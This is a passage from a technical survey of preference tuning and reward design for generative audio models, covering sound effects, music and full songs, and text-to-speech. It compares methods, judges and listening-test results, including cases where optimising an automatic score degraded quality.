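In *Tango 2*, Majumder, Hung and colleagues (2024) were the first to apply DPO to a generator of sound effects. They started from Tango, a diffusion model that turns a caption into about ten seconds of sound. To build their set of preference pairs, Audio-Alpaca, they used GPT-4 to change part of a caption, for instance from race cars to bicycles, and generated a clip from each version with Tango. The clip from the altered caption became the rejected clip for the original caption, so they knew what was wrong with it. Where a caption described a sequence, such as a man speaking and then a sewing machine, GPT-4 reversed the order or replaced one of the sounds. They also generated four clips from a single unaltered caption, some with as few as 5 denoising steps, and used CLAP to choose the winner.

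All of these pairs went through a CLAP filter, which kept a pair only if two versions of CLAP both scored the preferred clip higher, by a margin neither too small nor too large. This left 15,025 pairs, about 62% of them from altered captions. In principle, altered captions can teach a generator things that CLAP misses, because the label comes from the caption. The filter removes part of this advantage, because it drops a pair if CLAP gives nearly the same score whether the sewing machine comes before or after the speech.

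Diffusion-DPO needed almost no changes to move from images to audio. Tango denoises a compressed spectrogram, a picture of the frequencies present at each moment, and the team kept the value of $\beta$ from the image work. Tuning took 3.5 hours on two graphics processors. On 50 captions, with at least four raters per clip, the average rating out of 5 rose from 3.77 to 4.07 for relevance to the caption and from 3.81 to 3.99 for sound quality.

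The order of events hardly improved, with the error rate for order falling only from 88.2% to 87% on a separate timing benchmark. Raters did hear a better match on captions that describe a sequence, but the gain (0.32 points) was about the same as on other captions (0.28), so most of it probably came from the sounds themselves rather than their order.

### New pairs in every round

Audio-Alpaca is a fixed set, so its clips no longer represent the generator's output once tuning changes the generator. Hung, Majumder and colleagues (2024) made new pairs in each round of tuning for *TangoFlux*, a flow model that generates up to 30 seconds of sound. In each round, they drew 20,000 captions, generated five clips for each, and paired the clips with the highest and lowest CLAP scores. They tuned the generator on these pairs and used the result to generate clips for the next round. Five rounds required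 500,000 clips, which would take a person almost 1,400 hours to hear if each lasted ten seconds.

The CLAP score rose until the fourth round with new pairs, but when the team reused the first round's pairs, it peaked in the second round and then fell. Kuan, Kim and colleagues (2026) later saw the same pattern with a different scorer in *Improving Text-to-Audio Instruction Following*. Reused pairs helped at first, but after the second round the generator followed its prompts less well and its audio became less like real recordings.

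Hung and colleagues also changed the loss. Like the original DPO loss, the flow version can fall while the generator gets worse at both clips. Suppose the error on the preferred clip rises from 1.0 to 1.2 and the error on the rejected clip from 1.0 to 1.6. The gap has widened by 0.4, so the loss falls, although the generator now models the good clip less accurately. The team therefore added the ordinary training loss on the preferred clip:

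$$L=L_{\text{Flow-DPO}}+\mathbb{E}\,\big\|v_\theta(x^+_t,t,c)-v^+\big\|^2,$$

where $v_\theta$ is the velocity that the generator predicts and $v^+$ the correct one. Both errors still rose from round to round, but more slowly, and the CLAP score ended higher than with DPO alone.

The five rounds raised the CLAP score from 0.431 to 0.480. The team measured this with a different version of CLAP from the one that ranked the clips, so the gain is less likely to reflect quirks of one set of weights, but it could still reflect faults that the versions share. A standard distance between generated and real sound also improved, from 80.2 to 75.1.

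In a listening test on 50 difficult prompts, TangoFlux came first among four systems, with an average rank of 1.1 for relevance and 1.7 for quality. Tango 2 was second for relevance, at 1.9. The test did not include TangoFlux before tuning, so the results don't show how much of its lead came from the preference pairs and how much from a newer generator.

### Three scores for music

Music can have a high CLAP score and still sound bad. In *MR-FLOWDPO*, Ziv, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned two flow-based music generators on three scores at once. They generated 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts. One score, from a version of CLAP trained on music, measured how well each clip matched its prompt. Another, from a network trained on human ratings, measured production quality, which covers clarity, balance and freedom from noise.

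For musical consistency they built a score from HuBERT, a network that learns from recordings by filling in masked stretches. They retrained it on music and grouped its internal descriptions of short slices of sound into 1,024 clusters. Let $q_n(k)$ be the probability that slice $n$ belongs to cluster $k$, which depends on how close the slice lies to the cluster's centre. The score of a clip with $N$ slices is

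$$r_{\text{consistency}}(x)=\frac1N\sum_{n=1}^{N}\max_k\,\log q_n(k).$$

If the best cluster has a probability of 90% in every slice, the score is −0.11; at 50%, it is −0.69. The idea is that coherent music stays close to patterns the network has learned, while muddled music falls between them. But silence and noise also score high, so the team had to exclude clips with very high scores. The score is also an average over slices. HuBERT's description of each slice reflects the surrounding music, but the score doesn't measure whether a theme returns or a piece builds to an ending.

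Sixteen clips form 120 possible pairs per prompt, or 2.4 million in total, and the three scores can rank the clips in a pair differently. Ziv and colleagues kept a pair only if one clip scored higher on all three. Its lead had to exceed 95% of the differences on one score and the median difference on each of the other two. They then drew 30,000 pairs with a large lead in text match, 30,000 in production quality and 30,000 in consistency. The 90,000 pairs therefore contain no trade-offs between these qualities, such as a clip that matches the prompt far better than the other but sounds slightly worse.

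The team also wrote the scores into the prompt. During tuning, each prompt began with a line stating the preferred clip's three values, such as an audio quality of 8.24. When generating new music, they put in values that only 1% of the preferred clips had reached. On prompts from MusicCaps, training with these lines but without DPO raised the production score from 7.08 to 8.25, while the full method, which combines the lines with DPO, reached 8.10. DPO did more than the lines to steady the tempo, which the team estimated in successive windows of 3.3 seconds. The standard deviation across windows was 9.1 beats per minute for the plain generator, 8.7 with the lines alone and 7.6 with the full method.

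Professional annotators compared clips for 100 prompts, with five annotators judging each pair. The results below are net win rates (the percentage of wins minus the percentage of losses), with margins of error of 9 to 12 points.

| Comparison | Overall | Sound quality | Text match | Musicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, tuned against untuned | +25 | +12 | +24 | +20 |
| Larger model, tuned against untuned | +17 | +43 | +2 | +17 |
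| Smaller tuned model against MusicGen | +2 | +17 | −3 | +3 |

Tuning clearly helped both models, though it brought the smaller one only level with MusicGen overall.

Ziv and colleagues also collected 32,000 pairs from human annotators and tuned the smaller model on them. This version did about as well as one tuned on 32,000 automatic pairs from the same clips. But the comparison used only automatic scores, including the production and CLAP scores used to select the automatic pairs. Listeners might have preferred the version tuned on human choices.

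The added loss from TangoFlux did not help Ziv and colleagues. They used a tenth of TangoFlux's learning rate and a single set of pairs, so their model may have drifted less, leaving less for the added loss to correct.

### What CLAP leaves out

Ziv and colleagues' experiments show that a generator can get worse in a way its score doesn't measure. When they ranked pairs by CLAP alone, the CLAP score on their test set rose from 0.33 to 0.38, but the variation in tempo also rose, from 7.8 to 8.4. When they used all three scores, the variation fell to 6.0. Replacing the consistency score with one trained to predict how much people enjoy a clip raised it to 8.2, so the enjoyment score did not keep the tempo steady.

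CLAP also predicted listeners' judgments of the finished models poorly. On MusicCaps prompts, tuning lowered the smaller model's CLAP score from 0.29 to 0.28, but listeners clearly preferred the tuned version's match to the text. For the larger model, tuning raised the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD), which compares the statistics of generated and real clips, from 5.0 to 11.3. A higher FAD normally means worse sound, yet listeners preferred the tuned version. Modrzejewski and colleagues note that FAD correlates only weakly with human preferences for music. The increase may still reflect a loss of variety, which a test on pairs of clips would not reveal.

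Automatic scoring of sound effects falls short mainly on prompts that ask for several sounds. Kuan and colleagues argue that CLAP scores mostly reflect the dominant sound in a clip. A clip can score well even if it lacks a quieter sound or plays the sounds in the wrong order.

### Audio-language models as judges

In 2024, Hung and colleagues judged that language models that take audio as input were too noisy to choose preference pairs. Two years later, Kuan and colleagues replaced CLAP with such a model, a small version of Qwen2.5-Omni. For each clip, they asked the model whether each requested sound was present, one sound at a time, and then in what order the sounds occurred. The preferred clip in each pair had to contain every sound in the right order, while the rejected clip lacked a sound or had the order wrong. They took TangoFlux as it was before its five rounds and tuned one copy on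 these pairs and another on pairs ranked by CLAP.

| Pairs used for tuning | CLAP score | Three sounds, all present and in order | Human rating of relevance | Human rating of quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.365 | 33% | 3.39 | 3.38 |
| ranked by CLAP | 0.379 | 37% | 3.55 | 3.32 |
| checked by the audio-language model | 0.375 | 55% | 4.28 | 3.39 |

The version tuned on CLAP has a slightly higher CLAP score, but human raters judged that the other version matches the prompt far better. The table also includes a comparison missing from the TangoFlux listening test. One round of training on CLAP-ranked pairs raised relevance by 0.16 points and did not improve quality. Even after all five rounds, the released TangoFlux got three sounds right only 40% of the time.

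The percentages come from a larger version of Qwen2.5-Omni, which may make the same errors as the model that chose the pairs. However, its judgments of whether a sound was present matched those of human annotators 90% of the time on 150 generated clips. The human ratings come from only three people and 50 clips, but a difference of 0.73 points is unlikely to be due to chance.

The improvement depended on asking about each sound separately. In another version, Kuan and colleagues had the audio-language model describe each clip, then ranked the clips by how closely the descriptions resembled the prompt. This raised the share of correct three-sound clips to only 38%, about the same as with CLAP. A one-sentence description easily omits a quiet sound or leaves the order of the sounds unclear.

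Asking for an overall score can work even worse. In *CoTTAGE*, Lin, Hsu and colleagues (2026) had several models explain their reasoning and then rate how well clips matched their prompts. On one benchmark, Qwen2.5-Omni's ratings had a correlation of only 0.16 with human ratings, compared with 0.47 for CLAP. One prompt described a motor that speeds up, cuts out and slowly stops, but the clip contained a steady drone. The model described a motor slowing down and stopping, much as in the prompt, and gave the clip 4.5 out of 5, while people gave it 2.1.

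In *Resonate*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-Omni whether a clip contained the sounds in the prompt and used the probability of "yes" as the reward, instead of a written rating. On the PAM dataset, this probability correlated at 0.52 with human ratings, compared with 0.32 for the written ratings Lin and colleagues got from the same model. The set-ups differed somewhat, but how the model is asked evidently matters a lot.

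With this reward and GRPO, using 24 clips per prompt, Li and colleagues raised human ratings of relevance from 3.37 to 3.83 and of quality from 3.44 to 3.86, in a small test where ten experts rated ten clips. CLAP as the reward did nearly as well on automatic measures. The match to the prompt, as scored by a newer audio-language model, rose from 0.651 to 0.711 after tuning on CLAP and to 0.737 after tuning on the "yes" probability. The advantage over CLAP is much smaller than in Kuan and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because a single question about the whole prompt doesn't check the order of the sounds. *Investigating Group Relative Policy Optimization for Diffusion Transformer based Text-to-Audio Generation* (2026) still uses CLAP, adding it to two measures of closeness to real recordings to get the reward for TangoFlux.

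Training a judge on human ratings helps more than changing the question. Lin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Omni on rated clips to explain its verdict before giving a score, which raised the correlation on their first benchmark from 0.16 to 0.69. They warn that a generator tuned on this judge alone could still over-fit to it. The judge can describe a missing or misplaced sound but doesn't give the time of the fault. Most of the benchmark clips are under 30 seconds.

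## Full songs: expert rankings and several rewards at once

A song generator takes lyrics and a style description and produces several minutes of singing with accompaniment. It can fail in more ways than a generator of short clips. The vocals may skip a line, the chorus may never return, or the recording may be clean but the tune dull. Developers in 2025 and 2026 therefore tuned song generators towards several goals, and found that training for one goal could undo progress on another.

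### Two thousand pairs from expert rankings

In *StepAudio 3 Music Technical Report*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) had people weigh the different goals. Their token model writes songs of up to 5 minutes 30 seconds at 50 tokens a second, and a flow model turns the tokens into sound. They made four versions of each of about 500 prompts, gave each version its own description and lyrics, and generated four songs per version. Music experts ranked each group of four songs by melody, harmony, singing, sound quality and match to the prompt. The team kept only the pair with the widest gap in each group and ran DPO on the roughly 2,000 resulting pairs.

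Four ranked songs contain six pairs, and this rule keeps only one, the pair on which another expert would be most likely to agree. Collecting the rankings still took a lot of listening, since 8,000 songs of three minutes each would take 400 hours to hear once.

| Automatic score | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| SongBench, average of seven qualities (1–10) | 6.54 | 6.64 |
| SongBench, musicality alone | 5.64 | 5.75 |
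| AudioBox, enjoyment (1–10) | 7.63 | 7.71 |
| AudioBox, production quality (1–10) | 8.27 | 8.39 |
| MuQ-MuLan, match to the description | 0.416 | 0.447 |

All five scores rose a little. Experts chose the pairs, so training didn't directly reward the generator for exploiting these scorers. The gain of 0.11 in musicality is modest but not trivial, since the four commercial systems in the same report range only from 5.56 to 5.94. Feng and colleagues did not have listeners compare the model before and after DPO. Blind public votes placed the final model fourth on a leaderboard, but that ranking doesn't show how much DPO contributed.

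The generator can first write out a song's chords, melody and bars in a text notation, then produce music from this plan. Unlike an expert's ranking, which judges the song as a whole, the plan sets it out in order. When a language model edited the plan before the music was generated, the SongBench average rose by a further 0.08, compared with 0.10 from DPO.

### Goals that conflict

In *DiffRhythm 2*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tuned a flow-based generator of songs up to 210 seconds long. They first ran DPO separately for musicality, style match, lyric accuracy and audio quality. Improving lyric accuracy often reduced musicality. Improving audio quality could raise lyric accuracy but weaken the style match, while improving the style match tended to help musicality. They give no figures for these runs, so the size of the conflicts is unclear.

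*HeartMuLa* (2026) describes another song generator. Its developers generated four songs per prompt and built three sets of preference pairs from automatic scores. For lyrics, they preferred the song with the lowest phoneme error rate, the share of speech sounds that a recogniser gets wrong, over the one with the highest. For style, they preferred the highest MuQ-MuLan score over the lowest. For quality, the preferred song had to score best on both AudioBox and SongEval, a scorer trained on musicians' ratings of full songs, and the rejected song worst on both. In each set, the two songs in a pair also had to differ by a minimum amount, such as 10 percentage points of phoneme error.

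They trained a separate copy of the generator on each set and averaged the weights of the three copies. The results for English songs were:

| Version | Phoneme errors | Style match | SongEval (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 10.1% | 0.250 | 4.41 |
| Tuned for lyrics | 6.8% | 0.254 | 4.41 |
| Tuned for style | 7.6% | 0.284 | 4.41 |
| Tuned for quality | 8.2% | 0.264 | 4.45 |
| Merged | 6.9% | 0.257 | 4.43 |

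None of the three copies got worse on another goal, so the conflict is absent here. But merging had a cost of its own. The merged model kept nearly all of the improvement in lyrics and only about a fifth of the improvement in style match. If $\theta_0$ stands for the weights before DPO and $\theta_k$ for those of copy $k$, the merged weights satisfy

$$\theta_{\text{merged}}-\theta_0=\sum_k w_k\,(\theta_k-\theta_0),\qquad \sum_k w_k=1.$$

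Each copy's change is scaled down by its share $w_k$. All three copies produced clearer singing, so those changes reinforced one another, while most of the gain in style came from one copy.

On Chinese songs, phoneme accuracy and the SongEval score do conflict. After DPO and merging, phoneme errors fell from 10.7% to 8.1%, but the SongEval score dropped from 4.46 to 4.40.

Song length also affects DPO, because DPO adds up the log-probabilities of every token in a song. HeartMuLa uses 100 tokens per second of music, or 18,000 for a three-minute song. Suppose tuning makes every token of the preferred song 0.1% more likely and every token of the rejected song 0.1% less likely. The difference in log-probability is then about $18{,}000\times 0.002=36$. With HeartMuLa's $\beta$ of 0.1, the loss is $-\log\sigma(3.6)$, or about 0.03. Tiny changes spread over the whole song can therefore bring the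 loss close to zero, even if the generator hasn't learned which ten seconds made the rejected song worse.

### Which pairs each rule keeps

Jiang and colleagues trained two models, one for musicality and lyric accuracy and the other for style match and audio quality, to avoid the losses from merging four separately tuned models. For each model, the preferred song must meet both goals. Their description of the rejected song is ambiguous, but they mention three kinds in equal numbers, which fits songs that fail on the first goal, the second or both.

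Suppose a generator produces four songs for one prompt:

| Song | Musicality (1–5) | Words sung correctly |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 70% |
| B | 4.2 | 92% |
| C | 3.2 | 96% |
| D | 3.5 | 78% |

HeartMuLa's developers paired the best song with the worst on each goal. In this example, that method ranks A over C for musicality and C over A for lyrics. The two copies of the generator then learn from the same two songs with opposite labels, and merging the copies cancels part of what each has learned. Song B, the only one that does well on both goals, appears in neither pair.

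Suppose the rule in DiffRhythm 2 passes a song if its musicality is at least 4 and at least 90% of its words are correct. Only B passes both tests, so the rule keeps the pairs that prefer B to A, C and D. The pair with A trains the generator to give up a little musicality for much clearer words, and the pair with C trains it to do the reverse. Ziv and colleagues' rule for short music clips, which requires the preferred clip to lead on every score, would keep only B over D. An expert who ranked B first and D last would give the same pair, but another expert might care less about the words and rank A first.

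In DiffRhythm 2, the paired goals did better than merging four models:

| Version | Phoneme errors | Match to text description | SongEval, musicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | 27% | 0.34 | 3.46 |
| Four separately tuned models, merged | 18% | 0.37 | 3.57 |
| Goals paired before tuning | 13% | 0.40 | 3.93 |

Merging achieved about two-thirds of the improvement in lyrics but less than a quarter of the improvement in musicality, as one would expect if the two goals conflict. These scores are automatic. *DiffRhythm+* (2025) reports that the preference pairs for an earlier version were chosen by SongEval score. If Jiang and colleagues did the same, the gain in musicality partly reflects training on the metric used to measure it. Of the team's own versions, their ten professional listeners rated only the finished model, which they placed above three other open models overall and below two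 commercial ones.

### One stage after another

Another way to limit conflicts is to train for the goals in turn. Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LeVo 2*, argue that merging models and using paired goals both still average over competing aims. The original LeVo was a merged model, built from about 60,000 preference pairs according to Bhosale, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *VIBE*. For LeVo 2, the team first used a large fixed set of pairs to improve lyrics and prompt match. They then tuned for musicality on new pairs from the current generator, so the pairs kept up with its output. MusicRL also left the reward for overall taste until last.

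Lei and colleagues report that experts preferred LeVo 2 to other open models on all six qualities they rated. The team also enlarged the model and its training data, so the lead can't be attributed to the order of the training stages alone. A later stage may also undo the gains of an earlier one, because preference pairs ranked by musicality don't penalize errors in the lyrics.

*WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes WanSong, a diffusion model with nearly 25 billion parameters that generates songs of up to five minutes, with the voice and accompaniment as separate tracks. The team collected human preferences for musicality, lyric accuracy and prompt match, using prompts written for each criterion, and trained a reward model for each. They fine-tuned WanSong first with DPO and then with the reward-gradient method ReFL.

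Their reasons come from the noise levels at which each method works. DPO trains the generator at every level, including the noisiest, where only the broad outline of a song is visible. Chen and colleagues therefore consider it better for overall structure. But DPO only widens the gap between two songs, which is a noisy training signal and doesn't show precisely how to improve either song. ReFL uses the reward's gradient directly, but it works only at low noise, when the outline is already settled. It therefore mostly adjusts fine detail, and they warn that it is easier to hack. When ReFL runs second, it starts from a song structure that DPO has already improved.

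This is a sensible argument, but Chen and colleagues tested only the finished system. It had a phoneme error rate of 7.4%, compared with 9.9% for the commercial generator Suno V5.5. Without results from before DPO, between the stages, or with the order reversed, we can't tell how much each method contributed to this result.

### Rewards from the generator's own workings

In *ACE-Step 1.5*, Gong, Song and colleagues (2026) tuned their generator with a reward computed from the generator's own calculations, without human preferences or an outside scorer. A language model plans the song and a diffusion model renders it. While rendering, the diffusion model computes how strongly each moment of sound depends on each word of the lyrics. The reward is high if every word has a clear moment of its own, the words come in the right order and the dependence is strong. Gong and colleagues report that the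 reward has a correlation above 95% with human judgments of whether lyrics and sound are in step.

Unlike most rewards for music, this one depends directly on order in time. A song with two lyric lines swapped scores lower even if both are sung perfectly.

For the language model, the reward measures whether the model can recover the description $d$ from the music codes $z$ it has written:

$$\mathrm{PMI}(d,z)=\log p(d\mid z)-\log p(d).$$

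Subtracting $\log p(d)$ removes the advantage of vague descriptions. If "pop song" has a probability of 20% with or without the music, its score is 0. If the probability of a detailed description rises from 0.1% to 2% when the model is given the music, its score is $\log 20$, or about 3.

Gong and colleagues say this avoids the biases of outside reward models and human raters. It also means the generator's own mistakes go uncorrected, because a model that confuses two instruments when writing music will probably confuse them when describing it. The published comparison with other systems uses a version without reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show what these rewards achieved.

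### How well automatic judges predict listeners

Most newer judges are more accurate than MusicRL's reward model, which reached 60%, though they were tested on easier pairs. Ma and colleagues built the benchmark CMI-RewardBench, which includes 1,340 public votes from the website Music Arena and 500 pairs from their own collection, CMI-Pref. The prompts in CMI-Pref combine descriptions, lyrics and reference recordings. The table gives each judge's accuracy at predicting which piece people preferred. Kim and colleagues ran their reward model, TuneJury, on the same pairs.

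| Judge | Music Arena | CMI-Pref, musicality |
|---|---|---|
| CMI-RM (Ma and colleagues) | 73.4% | 78.2% |
| SongEval | 73.9% | 72.4% |
| TuneJury | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.8% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Qwen3-Omni | 59.6% | 60.4% |

CMI-RM has an advantage on CMI-Pref because it trained on other pairs from the same collection. When three annotators judged the 500 test pairs again, they agreed with the original labels 75% of the time. If this is the rate for individual annotators, the formulas used for MusicRL give a best possible accuracy between 75% and 85%, a range that already includes CMI-RM's accuracy.

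Ma and colleagues first trained CMI-RM on 110,000 pairs labeled by Qwen3-Omni, a much weaker judge, and then on about 6,600 human judgments. Leaving out the Qwen3-Omni labels lowered accuracy on Music Arena from 73.4% to 71.3%. After training on the human judgments, CMI-RM matched Qwen3-Omni's musicality labels on only 64% of pairs, so this second stage had evidently overridden many of the preferences learned in the first.

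An accurate judge can still mislead developers who optimize for it. HeartMuLa's developers used SongEval to filter training songs and again to choose preference pairs. On Chinese songs, SongEval gave Suno V4.5 a score of 4.55, HeartMuLa 4.48 and the first version of ACE-Step 3.69, which puts HeartMuLa 92% of the way from ACE-Step to Suno. Nine listeners who heard Chinese and English songs gave Suno an average rating of 76, HeartMuLa 70 and ACE-Step 67, which puts HeartMuLa only about a third of the way. The sets of songs differ, but over-optimizing for SongEval would produce a discrepancy in this direction.

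Chen and colleagues distrust SongEval for another reason. It was trained on only about 2,000 songs and hardly separates the leading systems. WanSong scores 4.55 for musicality and Suno V5 scores 4.56. They trained their own judge on 80,000 songs rated by people, and it gives WanSong 5.49 out of 10 and Suno V5 4.18. The extra training data should make their judge better, but the judge and the team's reward models may reflect the same annotators' tastes. Only a listening test could show which judge is more accurate.

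When people rated real recordings and clips from four generators for musicality, they rated the real recordings highest, but TuneJury ranked them third. Kim and colleagues attribute this partly to the scarcity of real recordings in its training data. They also used a program to adjust a generator's starting noise to raise TuneJury's score. For TangoFlux, whose music scored poorly at first, the output moved closer to real recordings and matched the prompts better. For a small version of Stable Audio Open, which started with higher scores, TuneJury's score rose but the music moved away from real recordings.

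TuneJury also averages part of its representation of a clip over time, so it is poor at assessing how a piece develops. SongEval was at least trained on whole songs, which musicians rated for coherence and clarity of structure.

Some goals can be measured without a learned reward model. Bhosale and colleagues, who generate background music for videos, combine CMI-RM with direct measurements of tempo and key. Direct measurements also have loopholes. Tempo software often reports half or double the true speed, so the reward also accepts half or double the requested tempo. A piece at 60 beats a minute can therefore get the full tempo reward when the prompt specifies 120.

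### Whether tuned music becomes more alike

Nearly all the scores above rate one song at a time, so a generator that reused the same melody for every set of lyrics could do well on SongEval and AudioBox. Feng and colleagues generated one song per prompt in their main comparison and note that this can't measure how much repeated attempts differ.

The clearest evidence comes from written notes rather than recorded songs. *SMART* (2025) describes tuning a note generator on AudioBox's prediction of how much people would enjoy the music. The researchers extended training from 200 rounds to 1,000, then repeated the long run without a KL penalty. After each run, they generated 1,000 pieces and averaged the notes of the first 16 beats. A clear pattern appears in this average only if many pieces play the same notes at the same moment. With stronger optimisation, predicted enjoyment rose, but the patterns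 also became more distinct, so the pieces had become more alike.

Picking the best of several outputs need not reduce variety. Kim and colleagues used TuneJury to choose the best of up to 32 clips per prompt. They checked two generators for loss of variety, and in both, the chosen clips differed more from one another as the number of candidates grew. Selection doesn't change the generator's weights, so the generator can still produce everything it could before.

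## Speech: rewards for intelligibility and the loss of natural intonation

Software can check generated speech against the text it was meant to read, whereas music has no correct answer to check against. A speech recogniser transcribes the clip, and a program compares the transcript with the text. The word error rate (WER) is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the text. The character error rate (CER) counts characters instead, which suits languages such as Chinese and Korean.

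Many speech generators also copy a voice from a few seconds of recording, and software can check how closely the voices match. A network trained to tell speakers apart turns each clip into a list of numbers, called an embedding. The closer the embeddings of the original recording and the generated speech are, the more similar the voices.

Neither check needs a human listener, so developers can score millions of clips. But a flat reading and a lively one can have the same transcript and voice. They differ in prosody (pitch, rhythm, stress and phrasing), which neither score measures directly.

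### From transcript to reward

Most recent speech generators are language models that predict speech tokens, so GRPO applies to them as it does to text models. In *Group Relative Policy Optimization for Text-to-Speech with Large Language Models*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had a generator read each sentence eight times and scored the readings with the speech recogniser Whisper.

The error rate alone is a poor reward because most readings contain no errors. If all eight transcripts are perfect, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the sentence. Liu and colleagues therefore added the negative log-likelihood of the correct text, which is low when Whisper gives that text a high probability. This distinguishes readings that Whisper transcribes correctly with high confidence from those it barely gets right.

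GRPO needs finished audio for every reading, which requires a second model, often a flow model, to turn tokens into sound. *Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) introduced DiffRO, which avoids this step by using a recogniser that takes speech tokens as input instead of sound. The reward is the log-probability that this recogniser assigns to the correct text, and its gradient passes back into the generator.

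The obstacle is that choosing a token is a jump from one table entry to another, which has no gradient. DiffRO gets round it with the Gumbel-Softmax, a smooth imitation of a random draw. If the generator gives token $k$ the probability $p_k$, the method adds random noise $g_k$ and computes

$$y_k=\frac{\exp\big((\log p_k+g_k)/T\big)}{\sum_j \exp\big((\log p_j+g_j)/T\big)}.$$

At a low temperature $T$, one $y_k$ is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0. The recogniser receives only the winning token, but training uses the gradient of the smooth formula, so the generator learns which tokens would have made the text easier to recognise.

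DiffRO cut the word error rate (WER) of CosyVoice 2, an open speech generator, from 2.75% to 1.89% in English and from 1.56% to 0.78% in Chinese. In a version fine-tuned to five speakers, the English rate fell from 4.26% to 3.28% with DPO and to 2.57% with DiffRO. *CosyVoice 3* (2025) describes using DiffRO with a KL penalty in the next version.

However, a reward computed from tokens can fail to reflect the quality of the finished audio. Gao and colleagues trained the generator towards a deliberately low audio quality of 2 out of 5. The tokens then scored 2.20, but a separate scorer gave the finished audio 3.77, only slightly below the 3.84 before tuning. The flow model had learned from clean recordings and removed most of the damage.

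### The Korean call-centre experiment

Shin, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody*, tested whether such rewards make speech sound better. They started from Llasa-1B, an open speech model, trained it on 36,000 hours of Korean, and then fine-tuned it on 18 hours of one woman's side of customer calls. They tuned this model with GRPO on 1.6 million text prompts, using nearly the same reward as Liu and colleagues. With $e$ for the character error rate and $\ell$ for the average negative log-likelihood, the two parts are

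$$u_1=1-\tanh(\tau_1 e),\qquad u_2=e^{-\ell/\tau_2},$$

where $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ set how sharply each part falls. The reward is their weighted harmonic mean:

$$R=\left(\frac{0.6}{u_1}+\frac{0.4}{u_2}\right)^{-1}.$$

Both parts lie between 0 and 1, and a low value in either sharply lowers their harmonic mean. If the transcript is perfect ($u_1=1$) but $u_2$ is 0.2, the reward is 0.38, compared with 0.68 for an ordinary weighted average.

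Twenty-seven people compared anonymous pairs of clips and chose the clip in each pair with more natural pitch and flow. Their 596 votes were converted to Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a system rated $\Delta$ points higher is expected to win with probability $1/(1+10^{-\Delta/400})$. This is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. The last column below gives each system's predicted probability of beating the untuned model, based on the difference in their ratings.

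| System | Character errors | Elo | Expected win rate against the untuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 2.90% | 1150 | |
| GRPO | 2.20% | 754 | 9% |
| GRPO with voice similarity | 42.63% | 879 | 17% |
| DPO, round 1 | 5.80% | 1097 | 42% |
| DPO, round 2 | 3.60% | 1190 | 56% |
| DPO, round 3 | 3.30% | 1064 | 38% |
| Supertone | 2.98% | 1047 | 36% |
| ElevenLabs | 4.74% | 955 | 25% |
| GPT-4o-mini-tts | 2.91% | 849 | 15% |

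The model tuned with GRPO had the lowest error rate but also the lowest rating. Listeners would be expected to prefer the untuned model about 91% of the time. Pitch measurements are consistent with the votes, as the tuned model's pitch varied less and its speech was close to a monotone. Similarly, tuning can make video generators produce nearly still videos.

The formula may explain why. Once a sentence has no transcription errors, the generator can raise its reward only by getting Whisper to assign the text a higher probability. GRPO rescales rewards within each group, so even tiny differences in that probability affect training. If flatter readings are slightly easier to recognise, training on 1.6 million prompts is enough to make the generator produce them regularly.

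Shin and colleagues then added voice similarity to the reward to try to make the speech livelier. Similarity rose, but the model often failed to produce the token that ends an utterance, so it kept going after it had read the text. This helps explain its error rate of 42.6%. Listeners still rated this version above plain GRPO, perhaps because they were asked about pitch and flow rather than accuracy.

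### Two hundred pairs at a time

Shin and colleagues instead used DPO on human choices. In each of three rounds, the current model produced new clips, people labeled 200 pairs, and the model from the previous round was the reference model. If each clip lasted five seconds, listening to one round's pairs would take a little over half an hour.

DPO started from the untuned model, not the one whose intonation GRPO had flattened, so the experiment doesn't show that preference tuning can repair a monotone voice. Only the second round of DPO was rated above the untuned model, and the model made more character errors after each of the three rounds than it had before tuning. The paper describes the first round's rating of 1096.5 as a rise, but it is a rise only relative to the GRPO model.

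The second round's lead isn't secure either, because 40 points could easily be due to chance, particularly for the best of three rounds. If the votes were spread evenly over the nine rated systems, each pair got about 17. The margin of error on the gap between two ratings is then roughly 80 points, even if every vote was independent. The 396-point gap between the untuned model and GRPO is far too large to be due to chance.

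The comparison with commercial services is less informative than it looks. Those services used their own voices, so listeners may have voted for a voice they liked. The untuned model also already outranked all three, probably because it had learned from one agent's real customer calls. The experiment shows that GRPO badly damaged this model's prosody, but the benefit of DPO remains unproven.

### When the same reward does no harm

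Liu and colleagues used nearly the same reward and found no such collapse. In their listening test, ten native speakers per language rated 30 clips from each version of CosyVoice 2. The average English naturalness score rose from 4.22 to 4.43 out of 5, and the gains were statistically significant in all four languages tested. They also tuned Llasa-1B, the model Shin and colleagues had started from. Its Chinese error rate fell from 7.73% to 1.30%, but its naturalness did not improve significantly.

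The amount of training may explain much of the difference. Liu and colleagues used 4,000 sentences, compared with 1.6 million prompts in the Korean experiment. CosyVoice 2 also generates some of the acoustic detail with a flow model that the tuning doesn't change, while Llasa's tokens encode the sound itself. A generator that mispronounces words can also improve more with a recogniser's feedback than one with an error rate of 2.9%.

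Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Explore the Reinforcement Learning for the LLM based ASR and TTS system*, give some support to the first explanation. In their runs, GRPO improved the error rate for about 1,000 steps, but the model deteriorated quickly after 1,500. DiffRO stayed stable for longer. They also mention that generators tend to speak more slowly during this kind of training, because slow speech is easier to recognise.

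Cai, Lin and colleagues (2026) report a newer result that falls between these two in *Training a Compact, Strong, and Realistic Text-to-Speech Model*. They used GRPO with rewards for words and voice, and the average error rate over nine languages fell from 5.41% to 5.01%. In a blind test, listeners rated the model about the same as before. Recogniser rewards can therefore make speech sound more natural, less natural or no different, and the error rate doesn't indicate which.

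### Can prosody have a reward of its own?

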